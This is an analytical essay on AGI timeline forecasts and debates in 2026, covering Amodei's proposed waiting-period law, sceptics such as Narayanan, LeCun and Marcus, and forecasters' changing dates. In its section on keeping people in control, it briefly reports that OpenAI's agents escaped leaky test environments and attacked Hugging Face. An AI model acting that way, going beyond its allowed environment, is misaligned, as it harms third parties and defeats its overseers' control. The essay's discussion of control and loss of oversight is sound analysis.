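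He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of progress, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* added an outline for a law. He still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first, AI promises great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely.

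The law would limit how quickly AI can improve itself. Amodei wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor without human intervention and understanding, but may soon be able to (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). He therefore wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if a qualified agency extends the period, before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, safety work would be exempt, and regulators could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei did not propose values for these thresholds.

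A waiting period would have its greatest effect in the situation that Christiano and Kokotajlo fear. In the earlier example, each generation of AI took half as long as the last, so the later ones took almost no time. If each new model had to wait 75 days before it could work on the next, there could be at most about five generations a year. But the rule would not limit how much better each generation could be, and a company could keep doing research with its older models while it waited.

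Anthropic's self-imposed 14-day wait is much shorter. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and may extend the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main purposes are to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Christiano wants a pause for similar reasons. Amodei says that no safety incident prompted the delay, and calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

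The Straits Times also reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and has paused the general release of new frontier models. Holding back a model may prevent misuse, but it also widens the gap between what AI can do and what the public sees if the company keeps using the model internally.

### Too weak, or self-serving

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Anthropic could no longer stop AI after six more generations of its model, Claude. Waiting 14 days each time would gain 84 days, and only if AI made no progress during the waits. He compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop.

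On the same assumptions, the waiting period that Amodei wants to make law would gain 360 to 540 days. That is roughly the extra year or two that he said could greatly reduce the risk, so Anthropic's own measure falls well short of his standard. Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too. In Häggström's view, a company on course to destroy the world has a duty to take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever others do. Amodei could answer that if Anthropic waited alone, a competitor a few months behind would soon overtake it, and the most advanced AI would arrive almost as early. This is a good argument for a law, but it depends on Anthropic being no more dangerous than whoever takes its place.

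In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". Amodei promises to stop if he comes to believe that Anthropic can't build AI safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks it can, or of how he would notice if he were wrong.

Other critics suspect that the warnings serve Anthropic's interests. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date for pretraining or will see when it starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October, as a risk to investors. Amodei presented it as a safety measure eleven days after the company's shares began trading. Tech Trenches accepts that the delay is probably real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that no one has said who will check the 14-day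 wait. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

The blog's argument about timing is weaker. Its author lists many warnings that came close to a product launch or a fundraising round, but admits he can't prove anyone planned this. Anthropic released products and dealt with investors so often in the autumn of 2026 that a warning on almost any date would have fallen near one or the other. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the essay came out, but index funds had to buy them that day regardless of the essay.

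A more serious charge is that the proposed law would protect the companies already in the lead. Testing, evaluators and lawyers take a much larger share of a new company's money than of Anthropic's. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that established companies would write the rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but ignores the problem of aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

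Anthropic's lobbying gives critics some reason for distrust. Tech Trenches reports that the company promoted a draft bill in Congress that would have overridden some state rules on AI, although Amodei now says states should be free to go further than federal law. Two days after the draft became public, a member of Anthropic's policy team said the company would change the part about state rules.

The waiting period is harder to explain as a way of keeping out competitors. Amodei's law would exempt companies that are not at the frontier, and a company with a significantly better model would have to wait before using it to extend its lead. If the law worked as he describes, the waiting period would slow the leader most and give those behind it time to catch up.

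## The case that it is further off and AI is an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that any single model could change the world within months and so justify a waiting period for new models. They set out their reasons in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They expect AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution did, but they think its effects will take decades because reorganising work around an invention takes much longer than inventing it. If they are right, AI feels ordinary in 2026 because most of the reorganising has yet to happen.

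### From a model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the adoption of those products, each of which moves at its own speed. Narayanan (2026) illustrated this with software in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in July. A better language model is a new method, and a coding agent turns it into a product. The first users tried "vibe coding", which means asking for a program and accepting more or less whatever comes back, and then learned to work more carefully. In the last stage, adaptation, the industry reorganises itself. Narayanan speculates that every team may have its own custom software and that software companies may disappear. He is confident that adaptation takes decades and that it has hardly begun, even in programming.

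Narayanan compares this to the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric one and kept everything else, which gained them little. They took about 40 years to learn that they could bring electricity to each machine and so lay out the whole factory around an assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired workers. He thinks companies that hope to swap an employee for an AI agent are making the same mistake as the first owners.

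He also thinks that faster coding speeds up software projects less than people expect, because coding was only about a third of the work to begin with. Engineers also have to decide what to build, and then test, deliver and maintain it. If a project takes 30 weeks and coding takes ten of them, agents that coded instantly would shorten it to 20 weeks, making it only one and a half times as fast.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, is hard to reconcile with this. The company says its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. If every line still needed as much deciding and testing as before, they could ship at most one and a half times as much. Either AI has also reduced the deciding and testing, which made up the other two-thirds of the work, or much of the new code is longer or less important than the old. Anthropic's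 figure isn't enough to tell which, and nobody outside the company has checked it.

The thesis never depended on models ceasing to improve, so better models do not refute it. In September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers who had adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them that they might have misunderstood it. Because gains like those of 2026 don't count against the thesis, it is hard to test before the 2030s or 2040s. Narayanan now says the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement makes the past a poor guide to the future, which is what Kokotajlo and Christiano expect to happen.

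### Doubts about superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" in the outline of their essay, which Stephens quotes in a blog post. In the keynote, Narayanan separated four things that people often expect to arrive together: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argued that none implies any of the others.

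He agrees that AGI is already here in the sense that today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved again. This would happen as people made them more reliable, connected them to existing systems and changed the regulations that keep them out.

A claim of recursive self-improvement could mean that a model suggests hundreds of small changes to its own design and keeps the ones that work, a form of automated search that researchers have used for years. It could also mean something much larger, that a model replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI. Narayanan expects near-term self-improvement to help mainly with qualities that a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency. He thinks AI is still nowhere near making the surprising connections between distant fields that lie behind great discoveries,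 apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics.

A bigger exception soon came in mathematics, with OpenAI's reported solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The result fits Narayanan's distinction between work that is easy to verify and work that isn't, but it makes his doubts about creativity harder to defend. Other careful people were also too cautious about AI progress. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By summer it had judged the prediction wrong, though on a closer look it found the case more ambiguous.

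Narayanan doubts that a machine could far exceed people at nearly everything, partly because many tasks have limits that no amount of intelligence removes. Chaos in the atmosphere makes it impossible to predict the weather precisely a year ahead, and a new drug has to go through trials that can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. He believes a surprising number of tasks are like weather forecasting, and that people are already close to the limit of what is possible in them.

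He also thinks that people's knowledge and tools limit them far more than their biology does. A visitor from the ancient world would find people today superintelligent, although their brains are no better than hers. AI is another tool, so each better model also makes the people who use it more capable. He thinks the important comparison is between AI working alone and people working with AI.

The first argument is sound for weather, but nobody knows where the limits lie for finding flaws in software or designing chips. A system could become extremely powerful by excelling at those two things and only matching people at the rest. The second argument is weakened by Mowshowitz's example of chess, where human help soon stopped mattering. Narayanan's argument depends on most work being unlike chess. Some of it probably is, because people don't agree on how to measure a good school or a fair verdict,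 and they may insist that a human be accountable for the result. But this would keep people in charge without making them better at the job than a machine.

### Keeping people in control

Narayanan compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who lets the machine do the lifting but decides what it lifts. He rejects thought experiments in which AI systems own and run companies and everything depends on whether they are aligned. He thinks such a world would already be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, even if the systems behaved well. He argues that governments should prevent it and accepts that this will take difficult political work.

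Competition is the weak point in this argument. A company that has a person approve every important decision may lose business to one that doesn't, so each company can have good commercial reasons to give up a little more control. Narayanan thinks today's agents are too unreliable for this to happen quickly. If they become reliable, laws will have to slow the loss of control instead.

People can also lose control of a system that nobody put in charge, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics about today's AI, blames the people who built the test environment. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he says that the agents did what OpenAI asked of them, that the test environments were "leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents are "totally preventable". Anyone who regards AI as a normal technology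 would naturally see the attack this way, as engineers would see a burst boiler. He may be right about the July attack. But AI agents, unlike boilers, get better at finding weak points each year, and OpenAI failed to contain its agents despite having far more money and expertise than most companies that will use them.

### LeCun and the wrong route

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on the neural networks behind today's AI. He left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion to build a different kind of system. According to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he told Wired that language models are becoming really good at writing code, but that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all".

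LeCun's argument starts with the data that models learn from. Text is fairly easy to predict because it consists of symbols from a limited vocabulary, whereas the physical world is continuous and messy. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports his claim that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If her eyes send her brain two megabytes a second, she has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, as much as some 30 trillion tokens of text. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, though, since children born blind also learn to reason and plan.

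LeCun wants to build "world models", which predict what will happen if the system takes a certain action. A world model reduces each scene to a compact description of what matters and predicts how that description will change, because a model that tried to predict every pixel of a video would waste most of its computation on details like leaves flickering in the wind. A robot with a good world model could work out that pushing a glass two centimetres is safe and that pushing it ten will knock it off the table, and choose between them without trying either first.

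LeCun has not changed his mind, but the strength of his claim varies. In June he told a conference in Paris that better language models could be one path to more capable AI, though "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). By July he was again saying that language models would not lead to real intelligence. Like Altman, he has a company to promote.

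The events of 2026 count against part of LeCun's case. His complaint that language models only predict the next word no longer describes how developers train them, because later phases of training reward a model for solving problems. Agents also could hardly have attacked Hugging Face without some ability to plan and to anticipate the results of their actions. LeCun could reply that a computer network is still a world of symbols, like code and mathematics, and that language models were always going to do best there. The year's results in mathematics and programming don't show that he is wrong about the physical world.

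But AI research is mostly done in code and mathematics too. If language models can automate a large part of it, they may help to find the better design LeCun is looking for. He could then be right that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence and still be wrong about how long it will take. In June he predicted that the following year would not bring a "country of geniuses in a data center", Amodei's phrase for a vast number of expert AI systems. Nobody can check that until the end of 2027. His claim for world models is harder to test, because he has set no date for the first one.

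### Marcus and unreliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the late 1990s that because neural networks learn patterns from examples, they do well on cases that resemble their training data but can fail badly on cases that don't. A child who understands long addition can apply the rule to numbers of any length, but a network that has only learned patterns from worked sums may go wrong when the numbers get longer. Marcus favours "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with software that follows explicit rules.

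Small failure rates add up in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it will succeed 90% of the time. Agents that can notice and fix their own errors do much better, which is probably one reason agents improved first at programming, where running the code can show that it fails.

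At the start of 2025, Marcus predicted in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that agents would be "endlessly hyped" but far from reliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses. He also predicted that AGI would not arrive that year and that models would keep confidently stating falsehoods. He later counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions as correct, but he was grading himself, and some were very safe, such as that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. His prediction about agents was a good one. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes failing to pick an item from a menu on a property website.

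Looking back on 2025, Marcus wrote that many would agree that scaling, or building bigger models with more computing power, had reached diminishing returns. The sharp improvement in OpenAI's perplexity scores in 2026, which Pachocki credits partly to investment in computing power, suggests otherwise. Marcus also predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. He doubted that many people would publicly disagree, but plenty did within months. The prediction is still open for 2027, though people who use a weak definition of AGI think it has already failed.

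Marcus expected people to remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble, when Wall Street began to lose confidence in generative AI. The successful sale of Anthropic's shares in the autumn of 2026 is evidence against this. But he had also said that valuations might rise before they fell, so one good year for investors could not prove him wrong.

A profile on the website YesPress quotes him in April 2026 as calling Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the biggest advance in AI since the language model. Even if the quotation is accurate, he may not have given up his theory, because Claude Code puts a language model inside an ordinary program that runs commands and tests, which is close to the hybrid he recommends. But Claude Code does weaken the argument that AGI is far away because neural networks are unreliable. Developers can work around that unreliability without waiting for a new kind of network.

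The best current evidence for Marcus's complaint comes from Narayanan's team, who measured reliability separately from accuracy. They checked whether an agent gives the same result each time, handles small changes, detects when it has failed, and fails in ways that people can undo. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose greatly, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

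An agent that scores 70% on a benchmark might do the same 70 tasks out of 100 perfectly every time, and a company could safely give it those tasks. Another agent with the same score might have a 30% chance of failing at any task. Given one task a day, it would complete a five-day week without a mistake only 17% of the time. Narayanan found that common benchmarks for agents do not distinguish between these two kinds of agent. He concludes that for now an agent can do only two of these three things at once: be general-purpose, work without supervision, and handle high-stakes tasks.

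The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson, says that AI still can't do a single job from 2022 from beginning to end, not even a translator's. An AI that did 95% of a translator's work would fail this test, even though an agency using it might need far fewer translators. But Chollet's point helps explain why a model that wins prizes in mathematics has not yet replaced most office workers.

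### Learning on the job

A new employee may be of little use in her first week, but after six months she knows which customers pay late and which reports her manager reads. Language models lack this ability to learn on the job, which researchers call continual learning. A model's weights stay fixed after training, and it forgets what it learned during a task once the task is over, unless someone saves it. A company can give it written notes, but it has to start from them again each time, like a capable temp handed yesterday's folder every morning.

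Dwarkesh Patel made this his main reason for doubting that AGI was near. By June 2025 he had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show. Patel (2025) concluded that large companies were slow to use AI because the models lacked the basic abilities needed for normal human work, not because managers were stuck in their ways. He therefore rejected the idea that, even if all progress stopped, the AI of the time would change the economy more than the internet had. Narayanan, also a sceptic, disagrees with him about what is holding AI back, because he thinks today's models are already good enough to transform the economy, given time.

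Continuing to train a model while it is in use can make it worse, because new training may overwrite old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Narayanan says that most research on continual learning is about preventing this loss, and much less is about helping models improve over time. Besides storing new facts, people can struggle with a problem, sleep on it, and come back the next day with a better way of seeing it.

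Patel (2025) noted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies were paying a whole industry to create practice tasks that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. If the companies were close to a model that learned as people do, he argued, they would not need to train it in each skill beforehand, since it could learn Excel at work. This is decent evidence that continual learning was not about to arrive. It is weaker evidence that superintelligence was far off, because a company that wants to automate AI research has to prepare its models for only one profession. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is less sceptical about many of these obstacles.

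Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar case in October 2025 and then changed his mind about part of it. He told Patel that AGI was at least a decade away, according to Fortune (2025). The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that people should think of an agent as an employee or intern they might hire. By that standard, agents weren't good enough. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, attributes this to a lack of intelligence and context. Karpathy called the agents' output "slop" and preferred AI that only completed the lines he was typing.

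By the end of December, Karpathy was writing that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Fortune (2026) reports that he had gone from writing 80% of his code himself to writing 20%, and that in March 2026 he said he had probably not typed a line since December. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, writes that he was far from alone in his reversal. According to Alberto (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*, he joined Anthropic in May to use Claude to speed up pretraining research.

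So his judgement of coding agents was out of date within about ten weeks. According to The Decoder, he still complains that they build on wrong assumptions without checking, fail to ask when something is unclear, and write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. His remarks about coding are also not a retraction of his ten-year estimate for AGI, which rested on more than programming.

The agents that changed his mind still could not learn on the job. Anthropic had trained them better and given them better tools. The lack of continual learning is still a gap, but it matters less than it seemed to in 2025, since agents without it transformed the daily work of many programmers in a few months. Programmers adopted agents very quickly once the agents were good enough. This suggests that the models had been the main obstacle in programming, which fits Patel's diagnosis better than Narayanan's. Narayanan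 would call this early adoption and say that the slow stage is still to come.

Patel's view had also shifted by December 2025, though less dramatically. He still thought AGI would take another decade or two, and he expected continual learning to improve gradually rather than in one breakthrough. But he was "explosively bullish" about the long term. A human accountant learns only from her own clients, but if thousands of copies of a model worked in different offices and their developer could combine what they learned into the next version, every copy would gain the experience of all the others.

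## What forecasters predict and why their dates differ

Patel's estimate of another decade or two falls within the range of published forecasts, which runs from 2027 into the next century. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, gives some of the earliest dates and derives them from models of how AI speeds up research. The Forecasting Research Institute polls a standing panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the institute's latest dates for AGI. The website Metaculus combines predictions from anyone who submits one. AI Impacts surveyed nearly 2,800 authors of AI papers in 2023.

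Unless the table gives a probability, each date is a median, which means forecasters think the milestone is as likely to come before it as after.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
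| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes a set of tests, including a conversation test and a video game | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI: harder tests, including assembling a model car with a robot | October 2032 | None |
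| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI: better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | The same AGI | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, autumn 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | No major disruption to science |
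| AI Impacts, autumn 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 | No major disruption to science |

### The update of November 2026

In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, gave an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Mowshowitz notes that Eli Lifland's median was about 2030. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all said such an AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%, another large change. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo had put that chance at 23% in August, slightly lower than his previous estimate.

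METR's report on Anthropic shifted the forecasts most. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as they had before October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. The public can see the curve behind the 1.9 but much less of the evidence for the 80%, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report.

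For overall AI progress to go 1.7 times as fast, employees must become much more than 1.7 times as productive. Models also improve because companies buy more computing power, and AI has so far done little to make chips arrive faster. If software research and computing power each used to provide half of all progress, software research would have to go 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

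The paper uses several methods to turn this estimate into dates. One assumes that AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, and reaches a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty about the inputs. Another extrapolates Anthropic's figures for the share of its research done by AI, which gives late 2027. A third uses Anthropic employees' self-reported speed-ups and gives mid-2028.

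The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the group's full model, which simulates the coming years many times with different guesses for unknown quantities, such as how fast research taste improves. The group kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November 2026, and took their median arrival date. Very few simulations met this condition. In a typical one that did, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates became later.

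This procedure is reasonable if the model had the right structure and the authors only guessed its inputs badly. If the structure was wrong, the few futures it keeps may be no better a guide than the rest. The authors looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. Agreement among their methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. If METR overestimated AI's share of the speed-up, several of the dates would move later together.

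All these dates assume that nobody substantially slows down AI development on purpose. The forecasters want companies to slow down, so they hope this assumption proves false. Before August, they had not agreed on whether to make it. Their supplementary material implied that the dates allowed for things like government intervention, but some of them had assumed there would be none, as the AI Futures Project admitted when it clarified the condition.

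### How the group's dates moved before that

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by the end of that year, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It was 2027 when he joined OpenAI in late 2022 and didn't change for about two years. It then moved later, to 2028 in February 2025, the end of 2029 in August 2025 and December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then back to 2035.

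The later dates had several causes. Kokotajlo accepted an argument that AI that does well on research benchmarks will still have to close several gaps before it can do the real work. Lifland corrected mistakes in the group's model and took account of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. The group then built a new model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its date for full automation of coding was three to five years later than the old model's, mainly because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. Eleven months later, the size of this early speed-up surprised them.

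In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts earlier by a year or more. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that METR's time horizons were doubling faster than they had thought, about every four months by Kokotajlo's estimate instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he expected an automated coder to need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. At four months per doubling, that change alone makes his date about six months earlier.

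Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead therefore gave most weight to coding uplift in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). Coding uplift is how many times faster programmers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help, so they assume that the amount above 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

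Small changes to these guesses can move the predicted date by more than two years. With a doubling time of three and a half months, derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date is November 2027. If the current uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the date is spring 2030. The forecasters combined this method with two others, based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, and then adjusted the results by judgement. Kokotajlo's final median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070.

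Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) considered 2027 the most likely single year, but they later wrote in a note to *AI 2027* that their medians had been somewhat later. A forecaster might give AGI a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spread the other 50% over later decades. The most likely year would then be 2027, but the median would be the end of 2029. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander had told readers at the start to think of the scenario as perhaps "an 80th percentile fast scenario". When the group's dates moved later in 2025, several newspapers reported that it had abandoned a prediction of 2027. They had compared the old most likely year with the new median, which made the change look much larger than it was.

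### Why dates differ by decades

Forecasters' dates differ partly because their definitions do. Metaculus users expect weakly general AI four years before general AI, probably in part because the definition of general AI includes a robot that can build a model car. A model could pass every written test before robotic hands are good enough to meet that requirement.

The AI Impacts survey's medians for tasks and for occupations are 69 years apart, although a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too. The two definitions are nearly the same, so much of the gap must come from the wording, although Wesney (2026), in *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI*, takes it as evidence that most debates about AGI dates are really about definitions. People who hear "task" may think of something like translating a page, and people who hear "occupation"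 may think of a nurse or a judge. If a change of wording can move a median by decades, the median shouldn't count as a considered prediction of the year.

Dates also differ because some forecasts assume certain conditions, which usually make the dates earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave about an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it did. That implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the panel's unconditional median would be later than 2050.

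Some of the answers are old. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, before the summer's results in mathematics, and six months before METR's report. Metaculus's figures are from July, and AI Impacts' are three years old. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, but the survey covered harm instead of dates for AGI. Both experts and superforecasters thought a major disaster caused by AI was more likely than not by 2050.

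The same person can make two forecasts that seem to contradict each other. Imagine a forecaster who gives a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 if companies go at full speed. She also sees an even chance that companies or governments will slow down substantially, which would lower the probability to 10%. Her overall probability is the average of the two, 35%. If the AI Futures Project asked her to assume full speed, she would say a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive by the end of 2027, but she would tell a journalist who asked for a prediction without that assumption that it probably won't. Suppose her median date, allowing for a slowdown, is 2029, and she adds three years for someone to build a robot that can assemble the model car in Metaculus's definition of general AI and to test the whole system. She then expects general AI by that definition in 2032,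 as Metaculus's users do.

Definitions and conditions can't explain every gap between forecasts. Lifland and colleagues think there is a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028. The institute's experts expect AGI around 2050, even though it only has to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation. The evidence of the past six months might explain some of this gap, since Kokotajlo moved his median from 2050 to 2030 within a year. But most of the panel probably doubts that AI research can speed itself up as much as the AI Futures Project's model assumes.

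### Models and panels

A model built on trends makes its assumptions visible, but an error in one growth rate can ruin the result. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model predicted when companies could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. According to a retrospective by Alexander, quoted by a reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on how much companies would spend and on the price of computing, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over ten years, the first rate makes algorithms about 14 times as efficient and the second about 59,000 times.

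Ryan Greenblatt's August 2025 forecast is also sensitive to the assumed doubling time. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he assumed that time horizons would double every 170 days and predicted that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. Those eight or nine doublings would take less than three years at Kokotajlo's later rate of one every four months. Ramez Naam objects to the whole approach in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* because he thinks these trends greatly overstate the length of tasks AI can manage in real work.

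Panels are less exposed to a single bad assumption because their members make many different ones. But the members' reasoning is harder to find out, and the median hides how little they agree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. Experts can also agree on a test result but disagree about what follows from it. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey on this problem, asking eight experts and ten superforecasters what they would expect to happen if AI could automate AI research to various degrees.

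Models differ less from panels than it first appears, because the AI Futures Project also relies on judgement. Its members choose the inputs, weight the methods and adjust the answer. When they published *AI 2027*, their model's date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland said 2030 because he expected the model to have flaws he hadn't noticed. In August 2026 he thought he had been right to make this adjustment.

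### How good the forecasters have been

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened and concluded that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

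The 65% depends on the authors' choice to average categories of predictions. The individual predictions had an average of 75% and a median of 84%. By July, newer data had raised the authors' overall figure to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%. The scenario was less accurate about politics and public opinion. By mid-2026, China had not merged its AI companies' research as the scenario described, and the largest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public mind.

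A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the uplift from AI was only 17% of what the scenario predicted, and that the 65% came mainly from things like benchmark scores and data centres. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction, which matters because customers pay for useful work. The scenario's writers had also lowered their estimate of how much AI helped at the start of the scenario, which made the later uplift look further behind.

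By November, the same group thought AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario, although the earlier grading had put it far behind. The effect may have grown very fast in 2026, or at least one of the estimates may be badly wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on the institute's panel is substantially underestimating AI progress. The panel's forecast for mathematics looks slow too. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI's system reportedly solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. If the experts had spread their 60% evenly over the years, they would have given a result this early a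 chance of well under 10%. The result is consistent with the benchmark misses, though one early result can't prove a probability wrong.

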